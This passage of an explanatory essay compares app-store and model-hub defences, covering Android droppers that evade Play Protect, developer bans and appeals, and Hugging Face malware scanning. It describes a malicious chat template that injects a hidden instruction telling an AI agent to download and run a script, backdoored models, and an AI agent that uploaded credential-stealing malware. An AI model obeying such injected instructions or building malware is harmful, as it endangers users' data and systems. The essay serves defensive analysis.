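Scanners probably miss dormant apps at a higher rate than the test found. A laboratory can only test scanners on malware that somebody has already recognized, and AV-Comparatives collected its samples in the few weeks before the test. An approved app whose trigger hasn't yet been met would be missing from the malicious set and could be among the clean apps.

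### How attackers adapted

Google first tried its protection against financial fraud in a few countries, including Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and India. In 2025 ThreatFabric found that criminals had redesigned their droppers to evade it. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the new droppers requested no risky permissions and at first showed only a harmless update screen. They fetched or unpacked the payload after the user tapped "Update", and the payload then requested the risky permissions.

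The payload probably wasn't blocked because Google's rule applies to apps from sources such as browsers and messaging apps, and this one came from an app already on the phone. Play Protect could still warn about the payload in a separate scan, but the user could choose to install it anyway. ThreatFabric calls this a critical gap. By then, even simple programs that steal text messages came inside droppers, which they hadn't needed before. *Android Droppers Evolve Beyond Banking Trojans to Spread SMS Stealers and Spyware* (2025), by Thailand's national computer security team, ThaiCERT, mentions outbreaks in several Asian countries.

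Google replied that Play Protect had protected users against these versions before the report, and that it had found none of them on Google Play. This is compatible with ThreatFabric's account, because a scanner can recognize a malicious app and still let the user install it. Google could close the gap by applying the rule on risky permissions to apps that other apps install, though this would also affect legitimate file managers and small app stores.

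Other criminals attack the scanner itself. Trend Micro reported in 2022 that the banking trojan Octo could disable Play Protect. ToxicPanda 2.0, which the security company Zimperium described in August 2026, instead asks for permission to act as a VPN, a service that normally routes a phone's internet traffic through an encrypted connection. It then blocks traffic from Google Play and Google Play Services, according to ThaiCERT's *ToxicPanda 2.0 Malware Uses VPN Permissions to Block Google Play* (2026). The trojan has fake screens for 349 financial apps in 16 countries. Malwarebytes' *ToxicPanda 2.0 can take over your Android phone and banking apps* notes that victims get it from outside Google Play.

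Without a connection to Google, Play Protect can still look for well-known malware, and live detection can still analyze behavior on the phone. But the phone can't send Google an unfamiliar app or receive new rules, the two things it most needs to do against a new trojan. Android could warn the owner when a VPN app blocks Google's services but lets other traffic through. Some people use VPN apps this way for privacy, so a warning would be better than an automatic block.

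Google has also limited what malicious apps can gain when scans miss them. Android now hides one-time login codes in text messages from most apps for three hours, so an app that steals messages may get only expired codes.

### Privacy, false alarms and control of the phone

Scanning requires information about which apps people use, and that can reveal an illness, a religion or a job search. The daily scan limits this by contacting Google only about suspicious apps, and the code-level scan requires consent. Live detection analyzes behavior inside Private Compute Core, an isolated part of Android that restricts the information about individual users available to servers and other apps. However, *Private Compute Core Architecture* (2022) says that the features running there can be closed source, so outsiders can't simply read the code to see what behavior a detector flags. Publishing the code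 would help researchers check Google's promises, but it would also help criminals.

False alarms are a bigger problem for developers than for most users. Play Protect wrongly flagged 1.6% of the clean apps in AV-Comparatives' test. If that rate applied to web downloads, and 3.8% of those were unwanted, as in 2019, nearly three in ten warnings would be about harmless apps. A small developer who distributes an app from a website could lose many customers to such a warning. Users could also learn to ignore the warnings and tap "Install anyway", which droppers rely on them to do.

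Google decides what counts as harmful, but the phone's owner can override it by turning a disabled app back on or switching Play Protect off. Scammers exploit this by talking victims through the settings over the phone, so since 2025 Google has prevented people from turning Play Protect off during a call. This restricts users very little, because anyone who wants it off can hang up first.

Other security companies have much less power over the phone than Google does. AV-Comparatives notes that new versions of Android may restrict their apps further, and Shen and colleagues say such limits are why malware stays on phones for weeks. But giving every antivirus app the power to delete other apps would be risky, because malware can pose as an antivirus app, as SharkBot's droppers did. Google could instead grant the power to a few companies it has vetted, which would give users a second opinion.

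### What device scanning depends on

Play Protect can act after approval because Google can observe the installed copy of an app and disable it remotely. Norton's app could find harmful apps but not disable them, and they stayed on devices for weeks. The ToxicPanda 2.0 malware leaves Play Protect in place but blocks its connection to Google.

Many phones never had that connection. AV-Comparatives notes that Play Protect is typically unavailable in mainland China and on modified versions of Android such as LineageOS. If someone copies an app onto one of these phones, Google cannot learn what the app does there or switch it off.

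## Identity checks and account bans against repeat offenders

Apple and Google close the accounts of developers they catch cheating and check who is behind each new account, because a developer can still submit another app after one is disabled on people's phones. A ban deters such a developer only if starting again costs more than the next forbidden app is likely to earn.

### What it costs to start again

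Suppose an evader's app gets past review with probability *q* and then earns *R* dollars a day until the store removes it after *T* days. If each attempt needs a new account and costs *C* dollars in all, the average profit per attempt is *qRT* − *C*.

Kaspersky's survey of underground forums, which ended in 2023, found sellers asking $60 to $200 for a Google Play developer account. Google charges $25 to register one, according to FoxData's *Google Confirms Android Developer Verification Mandate*. Buyers presumably paid the extra for an account that was not linked to them. Google has tightened its checks since then, so accounts may cost more now.

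The table assumes an account price of $200. The other numbers are invented: disguising the app for a new submission costs $300, half of all attempts pass review, and an approved app earns $100 a day for 30 days.

| What the store changes | Average income | Cost | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $1,500 | $500 | $1,000 |
| Accounts become twice as expensive | $1,500 | $700 | $800 |
| Review lets through one attempt in four | $750 | $500 | $250 |
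| The store removes the app after 10 days | $500 | $500 | $0 |
| All three | $250 | $700 | −$450 |

An account would have to cost $1,200, six times the highest price reported, for its price alone to wipe out the profit. Finding the app 20 days sooner would also wipe out the profit.

A company with honest apps has much more to lose from a ban. If its apps bring in $10,000 a month, a ban costs it more in a week than the evader in the first row makes per attempt. Uber gave in when Apple's chief executive threatened to expel it, but someone using a throwaway account has little reason to give in. A mistaken ban therefore hurts an honest developer far more than a justified ban hurts a fraudster.

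Lawsuits can also deter repeat offenders. Google's *How we fought bad apps and bad actors in 2023* (2024) reports that the company sued two people it accuses of lying to get fraudulent investment apps onto Google Play. Lawsuits are a weak deterrent against anyone a court can't find or reach.

### Checks on new developers

Individuals join Apple's developer program under their legal names. Organizations also need a D-U-N-S number, which the data company Dun & Bradstreet uses to identify businesses. In 2025 Apple refused more than 138,000 enrollments.

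Google has added similar checks in stages. Its *How we fought bad apps and bad actors* (2023) mentions checks of phone numbers, email addresses and other proof of identity. In 2023 Google began requiring D-U-N-S numbers from organizations and set a testing rule for developers with new personal accounts. Under the rule, they can't release an app to the public until 12 testers have stayed in a closed test for 14 days. Caddora's *Seventeen store rejections in three months* (2026), a solo developer's log, records a release delayed by this rule in October 2026.

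The rule slows down evaders who wait for one ban before preparing the next account. If their apps last 30 days, they could go through about 12 accounts a year without the rule and about 8 with it, which would cut their yearly profit by a third. The people behind the Anatsa trojan kept a clean backup app under a second account, and anyone who does this loses no time. Honest beginners can't avoid the delay so easily, and they also have to find 12 willing people.

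A business number shows that a company exists, but the company may still be dishonest. A Hong Kong company was among those behind the deepfake apps that WIRED exposed.

Criminals can also take over an account that has already passed the identity checks. DoubleVerify's *Zombie apocalypse* describes hackers breaking into Google Play accounts left inactive for months or years and using them to release fraudulent games. DoubleVerify, which sells protection against advertising fraud, noticed this in late 2025 and attributes it to the extra scrutiny of new accounts. A store could respond by repeating the identity check when a long-inactive account submits an app from an unfamiliar device or changes its bank details. It should also contact the original owner before banning the account, since the owner may be a victim.

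### Linking accounts to one operator

A ban costs the evader much more when the store can link their accounts. Suppose the evader runs ten apps under ten accounts, each app earning $100 a day with 15 days left on average. If the store finds one app and links it to the other nine, the evader loses the roughly $13,500 those nine would have earned.

*How Did That Get In My Phone?* found makers of unwanted apps spreading their products over many developer accounts, so that some apps survived when the store removed others. Apple (2022) says that it monitors for related accounts and terminates them quickly. A store can compare several details, though each has innocent explanations:

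| Shared detail | Why it suggests one operator | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Bank account or payment card | The money goes to the same person | An agency handles payments for several clients |
| Computer or internet connection | The same person may be signing in to both accounts | Colleagues share an office, or someone bought a used computer |
| Code or signing certificate | The apps come from the same workshop | Both developers used the same app-building service |
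| Website or contact address | Both listings lead to the same business | A contractor set up both listings |

A store can link accounts automatically by comparing their apps' code, but these links can be wrong. *Mixed Signals* found apps by different authors with the same signing certificate, partly because app-building tools and software factories have become more common. A store that banned everyone who shared a certificate with a fraudster could expel many unrelated developers who used the same service.

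Sebastián and Caballero, in *Towards Attribution in Mobile Markets*, describe a more careful method. It starts with an account already known to be malicious, searches the details of its apps and their versions for links to other accounts, and repeats the search from each account it finds. The resulting graph records how the method reached each account. According to Sebastián, the method found more accounts than antivirus companies did in 94% of cases. That figure doesn't show how many of the extra links were wrong, but a person can check them using the recorded steps. If a developer appeals, a store could show them the disputed step.

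How often banned developers return is harder to establish. *Demystifying Removed Apps in iOS App Store* (2021) examined developers who had lost apps and found that 73% had lost every app they had released. Most of these developers, over 230,000, had released only one app. Some may have been fraudsters using disposable accounts, and others may have been beginners whose app Apple removed as outdated. The study reports that 438 developers had exactly 100 removed apps and none had more, which suggests that the data was capped at 100 per developer.

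A developer who returns under another name also looks like a new developer in such data. To measure the return rate, a store would have to track a sample of banned operators, link them to their later accounts and publish how long each took to return. The closest public evidence comes from individual groups, such as the one behind Anatsa, which replaced lost droppers within days or weeks.

### Developer verification outside Google Play

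A ban from Google Play used to leave a developer free to distribute Android apps elsewhere. Google's *Understanding Android developer verification* describes a program meant partly to combat scams by "repeat perpetrators". According to Digital Watch's *Google to require developer identity checks for sideloaded Android apps*, developers must give Google a legal name, address, email address, phone number and possibly government identification. They must also register their apps, and phones with Google's services block normal installation of unregistered ones.

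The rule took effect on September 30, 2026, in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand. Google first planned to cover every app installed in these countries, but it began with participating stores. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Android developer verification will reach every install source* that the worldwide rollout starts in January 2027 with seven distributors, including Google Play and the stores of Samsung and Xiaomi, and reaches all other sources over several months.

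Google says registered apps already make up over 99% of Android installations, but that total includes Google Play, where nearly all apps are registered. The verification program newly affects apps from outside the store. In June, Google's *Android developer verification* described coverage of those apps only as "a large majority".

Verification mainly helps by letting a ban follow a developer from one source to another, though it doesn't inspect what an app does. It should also hinder droppers once it covers all sources, because the trojan a dropper installs is a separate app and would need its own registration. A criminal could register the trojan with a stolen identity, but Google could then block every app registered under that identity at once.

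The Keep Android Open campaign objects to requiring people to pay a fee, identify themselves and get Google's approval before they can share software. Its warning that nobody will be able to develop for Android without registering centrally overstates the current rules. Students and hobbyists can share apps with up to 50 devices without a fee or government ID, and experienced users can still install unregistered apps through what Google calls an advanced flow. Keverenge (2026) notes in *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here* that this route is deliberately inconvenient. Some inconvenience is necessary because a scammer on the phone could otherwise quickly talk a victim through it.

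The objection to central control is stronger. The rule applies to more than 95% of Android devices outside China, according to a count by the open-source app catalog F-Droid cited in The Hacker News' *Google Sets Sept. 30 Deadline for Android Developer Verification in Four Countries* (2026). A developer whom Google wrongly refuses would lose normal access to nearly all of them. Udinmwen's *Russia is preparing for a possible restriction that Google has not announced* (2026) describes the Russian government's fears that the checks could make the country's apps harder to install.

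### Why fewer bans may not mean fewer offenders

The stores' yearly totals have moved in opposite directions since 2022:

| Year | Accounts Google banned | Rule-breaking apps Google kept out | Developer accounts Apple terminated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 173,000 | 1.43 million | 428,000 |
| 2023 | 333,000 | 2.28 million | nearly 118,000 |
| 2024 | over 158,000 | 2.36 million | over 146,000 |
| 2025 | over 80,000 | over 1.75 million | 193,000 |

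Google's 2025 figures don't prove that its protections discourage bad actors, although Google presents them as proof. Suppose 200,000 fraudulent accounts try to publish in one year and Google bans 80% of them, or 160,000. If it bans 80,000 the next year, the reason could be that only 100,000 tried and Google caught the same share. It could also be that 200,000 tried again and Google caught only 40%, or that Google stopped half of them during registration, before they had accounts to ban.

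Google also changed which bans it counted. For 2023, it counted bans for violations such as confirmed malware and repeated severe rule-breaking. For 2024 and 2025, it counted accounts that "attempted to publish harmful apps", so the figures for those two years are the most comparable. Bans fell by half between them, while the number of apps kept out fell by only about a quarter, so Google banned fewer accounts for each app it stopped. That could be because more of the blocked apps were honest mistakes or because each offender had fewer accounts.

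Google and Apple have both credited better defenses for falling totals. Google said identity checks had helped reduce the number of accounts used for rule-breaking apps in 2022. It then banned nearly twice as many accounts in 2023 as in 2022, and said it was identifying bad actors more effectively. Apple's terminations fell from 802,000 in 2021 to 428,000 in 2022, which Apple attributed partly to blocking fraudulent accounts before they were created. But Apple also refused fewer enrollments, down from 153,000 to nearly 105,000, though it may have stopped more people at an earlier step that this figure doesn't include.

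Apple's total fell again in 2023 (Apple, 2024), then rose in the next two years. Pixel Envy's *Apple Gets Its Annual Fraud Prevention Headlines* asks whether the 2024 increase reflected weaker controls or more attempts at fraud, and whether outsiders could ever tell. Some offenders may also have moved from Google to Apple.

Account prices would be a useful independent measure. If Google's checks were making accounts scarce, underground sellers should be charging more for them. If bans fell because detection had weakened, accounts would last longer and operators would need fewer replacements, so prices would be more likely to fall. Extending Kaspersky's price survey beyond 2023 could help distinguish between these explanations.

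### Complaints about wrongful bans

Apple terminated 193,035 developer accounts in 2025, and 192,702 of those terminations cited section 3.2(f) of its developer agreement, which forbids dishonest or fraudulent acts. If 1% of these were mistakes, about 1,900 developers wrongly lost their accounts.

In the forum post *Apple destroyed four years of work and never told us why* (2026), a team of six says Apple flagged its account in May 2026. The team says it asked six times what it had done wrong, and Apple's App Review Board replied twice with the same general text about manipulative behavior. The post has gaps, since it first describes one free app without purchases and later mentions three removed apps and frozen earnings. Apple could have filled these gaps by naming the app and the violation.

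Other complaints involve things that both honest developers and evaders may do, such as resubmitting an app repeatedly. In *3.2(f) triggered*, a developer who repeatedly changed an app after reviewers called it "overtly sexual" without saying what to fix asks whether resubmitting alone counts as evasion. *Pending Termination under Section 3.2(f)* quotes a January 2026 notice from Apple in another case, which suggests that it can. Apple wrote that the submissions had repeatedly broken its guidelines "in an attempt to evade the review process".

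Stores have reason to worry about resubmissions, since Amazon approved an unchanged skill containing hate speech on its third submission. But a developer who gets vague feedback has to guess what to fix, and each wrong guess adds a rejection to their record. *From an Uber driver to a solo app founder* describes a developer who appears to have lost an account over sample rides prepared for the reviewer. Apple asks developers to make their apps testable, but content made for reviewers can look like cloaking.

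Phillip Shoemaker, the former head of App Review, blames a change in who issues 3.2(f) terminations. In posts that Tsai quotes, he writes that a separate fraud team used to issue them, for offenses such as payment fraud and fake ratings. Since about the middle of 2026, he has seen App Review issue them itself. This means a reviewer who is annoyed by a developer's tenth resubmission can help decide whether that developer is dishonest.

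Shoemaker no longer works at Apple, so he can't see whether someone outside App Review checks these decisions. The January notice also came before the change he describes, so Apple was already treating repeated violations as evasion. His argument about the conflict of interest holds even if he has the date wrong.

He has also accused marketing agencies of staging fake activity around a rival's app to get it banned, though mobilegamer.biz's *App Store fraud crackdown wrongly nukes accounts and withholds millions from devs*, which reports the accusation, names no specific case. The developer Viktor Seraleev suspected something similar after Apple closed his account in 2023. Tsai (2026), in *Developer Accounts Removed*, quotes him as confident that someone had bought fake reviews for his apps.

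*Developer files antitrust suit vs Apple over arbitrary App Store gatekeeping* (Communications Litigation Today, 2024) suggests another cause for what appears to be the same ban, now the subject of a lawsuit. It reports that Apple had linked the account to terminated ones without naming any. The developer therefore could not show that the link was wrong. A commenter on Tsai's blog doubts that Seraleev is still a good example of mistreatment, since he now advises others about App Review and says he has a personal manager at the App Store.

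The AI company Ex-Human sued Apple in federal court in California in spring 2026. iClarified's *Apple Sued by AI Startup Over App Store Ban* (2026) reports that Apple cited dishonest or fraudulent activity when it removed the apps Botify and Photify, but gave no examples. Ex-Human calls the enforcement arbitrary and says Apple is withholding $500,000. AppleInsider's *AI startup suing Apple over alleged arbitrary enforcement of App Store rules* reports that Ex-Human had faced accusations of enabling sexualized chats with underage characters and undressing real people.

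If those accusations are true, Apple had good reason to remove the apps, but that alone would not show fraud or settle who should get the money. Ex-Human's contract also lets Apple remove apps without cause, and the music app Musi lost its case because of the same term.

### Apple's position and its appeal figures

Apple says that it treats developers fairly and that its bans protect customers and other developers. Apple's *App Store annual report on P2B internal complaint-handling system*, which European Union law requires, lists hidden features, bait-and-switch, subscription scams and fake reviews among the reasons Apple upheld bans.

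Few appeals against termination succeed. In 2025 developers appealed 10,127 terminations, and Apple restored 499 accounts, or about 5%. In 2024 it restored 225 accounts from 8,132 appeals, or about 3% (iClarified, 2025). Apple says most appeals fail because most of the appealed terminations were for fraud. This assumes that Apple was right about the fraud, which is usually what the developer disputes.

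The European complaint channel is much smaller but more informative. Over five years to July 2025, Apple received 211 complaints about removals, suspensions and terminations and reversed 22 decisions, about 10%. Some reversals followed promises to fix a violation, so they don't prove that Apple erred. In the latest year, however, Apple's own investigation found evidence in favor of two accounts it had flagged for termination, and it kept them. Complaints took about four days on average, compared with months for the team of six.

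### What a fair ban needs

A developer can't answer an accusation without knowing what it is. Tsai, in *Digital Will Sues Apple Over Developer Account Termination*, quotes a complaint about a notice that gave no specific facts but required any appeal to be filed within 14 days and to explain "the issues Apple identified". A fair notice would name the app, version, date and conduct, and include a screenshot or recording if one exists. If an account was banned for its link to another account, the notice would identify that link, such as a shared bank account.

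A store can show what it found without explaining how it found it. Apple could object that fraudsters would learn from the evidence how to avoid detection, and Oberheide and Miller gave Google a similar warning in 2012. But a fraudster already knows that the puzzle game contains a casino, so showing that finding would tell them nothing new. If a finding would itself expose a detection method, an independent reviewer could examine it in confidence.

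Someone outside the review team should decide whether conduct was fraudulent, and a different person should hear any appeal. The store could remove a dangerous app and freeze the account immediately to protect users while the case is decided fairly. It could also hold back enough money for refunds until the decision is final. If a developer only keeps resubmitting a bad app, the store could limit new submissions to protect reviewers' time without accusing the developer of fraud.

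Google's treatment of Caddora shows why developers should also be able to appeal the severity of a penalty. Google suspended one of the developer's apps over an old screenshot and refused the first appeal. It accepted a later appeal after 20 days and changed the suspension to a removal, which doesn't count as a strike against the account.

A second decision-maker would not be very expensive. In 2025, Apple removed 90,608 apps under its fraud clause and terminated more than twice as many accounts under the same clause, so more than 100,000 of those accounts probably had no app removed for fraud that year. A shorter check might be enough for them. If someone outside App Review spent an hour on each of the other accounts, the work would take about 50 full-time employees.

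## What a model hub can check before publication and control afterwards

A model hub is a website where people upload AI models for others to download. The best known is Hugging Face. *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026) reports that more than 18 million people use it to share over 3 million models. Jensen Huang is chief executive of Nvidia, the chip maker that agreed in September to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion.

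A model hub has much less control over what people publish than an app store does. Apple inspects an app before anyone can install it, and the iPhone keeps enforcing some of Apple's rules afterwards. Hugging Face scans files after people upload them, and the models then run on computers that Hugging Face doesn't manage.

### What people upload

Each model has its own repository, a folder that also keeps earlier versions of the files. It usually contains:

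- the weights, which are the millions or billions of numbers the model learned in training
- a configuration file that describes how to arrange those numbers into a working model
- a chat template, if the model holds conversations
- a description, called a model card
- sometimes program code, for designs that standard software doesn't support yet

Suppose a clinic wants to summarize patients' letters without sending them to another company. It downloads a model, and software on the clinic's computer reads the configuration, loads the weights and writes the summaries. After the download, the model runs without the hub. An iPhone app runs in a sandbox, but software that loads a model can usually open any file that the person who started it can. Harmful code in the download could therefore read the patients' letters.

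### Model files that fetch or run code

The closest parallel to a dropper appeared in May 2026. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a repository that imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter model. Its model card was almost identical to OpenAI's, except that it told users to run a script. On Windows, the script fetched a program that stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. The script got its instructions from an outside website, so the attacker could replace the payload without changing anything on the hub.

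The repository reached first place on the hub's trending list in under 18 hours, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes. HiddenLayer, a company that sells security for AI systems, considers these numbers almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 657 had names that followed one of two patterns and looked automatically generated. Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it. Six repositories under another account had contained nearly the same script since April 24. A hub can search for reused code, as an app store can, and it could have a person review each repository before it appears on the trending list.

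The false Privacy Filter worked only if the user ran a script, but a pickle file can run code as soon as software loads it. Pickle is a standard tool for saving data in Python, the programming language most AI developers use. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains that a pickle file is a list of instructions that the computer follows in order to rebuild the saved data. An instruction can call other Python functions, including ones that run any code they are given. If the clinic's model came as a pickle file, it could contain an instruction to copy the letters, and the computer would carry it out before anyone asked for a summary.

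The safetensors format avoids this by storing only numbers and a description of how they fit together, with no instructions to carry out. Hugging Face, whose staff developed the format, reports that the security company Trail of Bits has audited it. Pickle files remain common, though, and Trail of Bits still calls their use a pervasive security issue in *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025).

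A repository with safe weights can still contain harmful Python code. A widely used loading program has an option to trust remote code, which lets it run Python files from the repository. Developers of new model designs have a good reason to ask users to turn this option on, but users who do are running a stranger's code.

ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarizes a case that the security company JFrog investigated. On November 24, an AI agent uploaded a fake Llama model with code that stole passwords and access keys. When the agent tested the model on its own machine, the code posted the agent's keys online. Five hours later the same account, under a new name, published a second malicious model, which drew no warning from Hugging Face. The hub disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no outside victims.

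Someone who needs remote code should read it first and then pin the version, so that the software loads only the files they have checked. Otherwise the uploader can change the code later, and the software may fetch the new version the next time it starts. Over-the-air app updates carry the same risk.

### Why chat templates matter

A chat model reads one continuous text, not separate messages. The chat template is a small program that builds this text before every reply, adding markers to show who wrote each part. It can also add sentences that the user never sees.

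In *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, the security researcher Düzgün (2026) describes scanning all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on November 26, 2026. He found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads in total. All five used GGUF, a popular format for running models on personal computers. GGUF keeps the template and the weights in one file.

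In one group of models, the template responded to a certain phrase in the user's message by adding a false instruction that told an AI agent to download and run a script. The trigger for this dormant behavior was in the template rather than in the weights.

The other group hid a Windows trojan inside the model files. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, dates the uploads to November 22 and 24. On November 26 the uploader rewrote the templates so that the models would ask users to run a command that unpacked the trojan. Like Anatsa's document reader, these models became dangerous to users through an update. Unlike the first version of that app, though, the model files already contained a trojan, so a screener could have found it before the update.

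Templates are much easier to inspect than weights because a person can read them. Many uploads are converted copies of well-known models, so a hub could compare each template with the original developer's and flag any added sentences or conditions.

Five malicious models out of 3.27 million is a tiny share, but Düzgün's result covers only the kinds of attack his tool could recognize. It also leaves out anything Hugging Face had already disabled, such as the repositories JFrog found two days earlier.

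### What Hugging Face and its partners scan

Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* states that the hub scans every file whenever someone changes a repository. A scan can take a few minutes. If it finds something unsafe, the hub displays a warning and advises the repository's owner to remove the file, whereas an app store would reject the app.

Hugging Face scans files with the antivirus program ClamAV. Another scan lists the functions that each pickle file calls and highlights suspicious ones. Hugging Face warns that the pickle scan is "not 100% foolproof" and that users are responsible for deciding whether a file is safe. It also displays results from other companies' scanners, including those of JFrog, Protect AI and, since October 2025, VirusTotal (2025).

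Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* reports that the company had scanned 4.47 million model versions by April 1, 2025, and found 352,000 issues in 51,700 models. Most of the issues are probably not attacks, because the total includes files that are only suspicious. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* notes that code inside model weights is not always malicious, so JFrog's scanner also examines what the code does.

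Scanners often give different results. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* explains that the company's scanner can flag a model that Hugging Face passes, and vice versa. In an older scan of over 400,000 models, Protect AI found 3,354 that could run code, and Hugging Face had not marked 1,347 of them (40%) as unsafe. Some of that code may have been harmless, so 40% is not the share of malware that Hugging Face missed. Like Apple's totals, the scanning companies' figures omit anything that nobody has found.

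Individual cases confirm that scanners miss some malicious files. In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs described two malicious models that Hugging Face had not marked as unsafe. The models looked more like tests of a method than a serious attempt to reach many people. Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours of ReversingLabs' report on January 20 and improved its scanner. An earlier upload posed as a model from the genetics company 23andMe and searched for passwords to cloud services. *Security concerns rise as Hugging Face hosts malicious AI models* reports that people downloaded it thousands of times before its removal.

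A scanner that checks for a list of dangerous functions can miss any that are not on the list. Trail of Bits offers a tool that instead accepts only functions known to be safe. This will block some harmless files, but their owners can usually convert them to safetensors.

A hub could also stop accepting new pickle files. The argument is the same as for Apple's ban on JSPatch, but a pickle ban would burden honest developers less because most of them have a safe replacement. Older models could stay available with a warning so that researchers could still use them.

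### What a clean file scan leaves out

A clean scan means that the scanner found no harmful code in the file. The scanner doesn't check what the model has learned. Somebody could train the clinic's model to leave allergies out of its summaries, and the file would have the same format and size as that of a model that includes them. Even a perfect malware scanner would pass it, because the harm is in the model's answers.

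The tools that search apps for triggers don't help either, because they look for conditions written in code, while a model's behavior comes from huge numbers of weights acting together. Screeners therefore have to test the model with prompts that might switch on a backdoor and check how it behaves after fine-tuning.

A model can also be dangerous without hiding anything. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) cites Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model. The model wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In a separate test, after the testers removed its safeguards, it complied with every harmful request. There is no reason a malware scanner would flag either version.

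### Comparing the controls

The table takes the app stores' main controls in turn and shows how far a hub such as Hugging Face can use them.

| App store control | Does a hub have it? | What the hub does or could do |
|---|---|---|
| Review before publication | Could have it | It scans after upload, but could hide new files until the scan ends and have people check risky repositories |
| Code signing | Has a voluntary form | Uploaders can sign their changes, and loading software could refuse unsigned ones |
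| Limits on later code | Has some | It offers a format without code, and could ban new pickle files |
| Scanning after installation | Could have it if users agree | Loading software could check each model against a list of known harmful ones |
| Remote disabling | Cannot have it for downloaded weights | It can only stop new downloads |
| Identity checks | Has them for some large companies | It could also check anyone who uploads code |
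| Bans | Has them | It can suspend an account, but the person can open another |

The number of uploads makes human review expensive but not impossible. JikGuard's *Cisco’s Foundation AI Advances AI Supply Chain Security With Hugging Face* (2025) repeats a statement by the technology company Cisco that Hugging Face gains a new model every seven seconds on average. That is 86,400 a week. At the pace of Apple's review team in 2023, about nine minutes per app, Hugging Face would need about 330 reviewers to check the new models alone, not counting new versions of existing ones.

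Those reviewers would learn little about the weights in nine minutes, but they could read a short script or notice a false company name. A hub would get more from a smaller team that checked only repositories that contain code, use a well-known company's name, or are rising quickly in popularity. The false Privacy Filter met all three conditions.

As in app stores, signing and identity checks show who published a file, not whether it is safe. Hugging Face has verified the profiles of large companies such as OpenAI and Nvidia since 2022, but this protects users only if they notice when a profile is unverified. Requiring identification from everyone would discourage students and hobbyists, most of whom upload nothing dangerous. Requiring it only from people who upload code would affect fewer of them.

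### Why nobody can recall downloaded weights

Disabling a repository stops new downloads but doesn't affect copies already downloaded. The clinic's model is a file on the clinic's own disk, and the software that runs it doesn't need the hub's permission or even an internet connection. A hub has nothing like Play Protect on the computers of people who download models.

Hugging Face could ask the makers of loading software to have it check a warning list whenever a model starts. This would help downloaders who don't want a trojan, such as the clinic, because they would delete the file once warned. It would not stop someone who downloaded a model to attack others, because that person could turn off the check or use different software.

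Disabling a model on one site does not remove copies on others. Hugging Face disabled the five models Düzgün found, but Faisal reports that one copy was still available through Ollama, another service for downloading models. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes copying on a much larger scale. In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, the image model site Civitai banned models that imitate real people and deleted at least 50,000. By July, users had uploaded over 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, often under names such as "Test model".

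The users also built a separate website where people could find a copy by its digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file. A hub could use the same fingerprints to block exact copies of banned models. But even a tiny change to the weights produces a different fingerprint, so this would mainly stop careless uploaders.

A hub also has to decide which models to remove. Hugging Face's rules forbid models designed to break into systems or write malicious code. In early October 2026, it took down a version of GLM-5.3 advertised in its name as "for offensive cyber". Stokel-Walker found that the same uploader still offered another version of GLM-5.3 with its safeguards removed. In July, the hub carried more than 6,500 models labeled uncensored or something similar. Hugging Face didn't explain why it removed one model and not others.

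One possible reason is that a missing safeguard doesn't prove what a model is for. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who makes a tool for removing safeguards, says it simply turns a model into "an answering machine". But if a hub judges purpose mainly by the name and description, an uploader can keep a model online by renaming it. The hub would do better to base its decision on tests of what the model can do.

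Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, points out that determined criminals can remove safeguards themselves, but that models with the safeguards already removed are available to everyone. Their availability is a good reason for a hub to take down the most dangerous ones, even though some copies will survive.

Takedowns often depend on complaints. Hugging Face's *Moderation* explains that reporting a repository opens a public discussion. This quickly warns other users, but it also alerts the uploader, who can start making copies. According to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, its reporters sent Hugging Face links to models for making sexual deepfakes, and the company removed only some of them.

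### What gates and licenses add

People can download a gated model only after requesting access. Hugging Face's *Gated models* explains that the uploader, not the hub, decides whether to use a gate. By default, anyone who shares a username and email address gets access immediately. The uploader can instead approve each person, ask further questions or exclude users in the European Union.

Manual approval lets the uploader turn some people away before they download the weights. The uploader can also withdraw access later, but this blocks only further downloads. The list of users' email addresses may be more useful, because the uploader can use it to warn people about a flaw. Gating access does not protect against a malicious uploader, who could approve everyone and would also get their email addresses.

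A gate also stops working once someone publishes an ungated copy. In the forum thread *Gated Repo Permission Still Pending*, someone advises a user waiting for access to Meta's Llama models to use another account's ungated versions on the same hub. That may be legal, depending on the license, but Meta then no longer decides who can download the weights.

A license can forbid certain uses of a model and give the developer grounds to sue or to demand the removal of a copy, but it has no effect on how the file works. A company that advertises its products has reason to obey the license because the developer can find the company. An anonymous user running the model at home has little to fear.

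### Models that stay on the provider's servers

A developer can also keep the weights and let people use the model through an interface. The user sends a prompt, and the provider runs the model and returns the answer. A hub can offer both downloadable weights and this kind of access. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* describes models that visitors can try in a browser or reach through companies that run them.

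If the clinic's summaries came from such a service and someone discovered the missing allergies, the provider could withdraw the model for every customer at once. If it had kept records, it could also search them for the affected letters. With a downloaded model, the clinic has to hear about the problem and check its own summaries. A provider can also refuse individual requests and close the accounts of people who misuse the model.

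The clinic would have to send patients' letters to another company, which it wanted to avoid. It also could no longer test one fixed version. A downloaded file stays the same until its owner changes it, but the provider can replace its model without notice, as a chatbot app's developer can.

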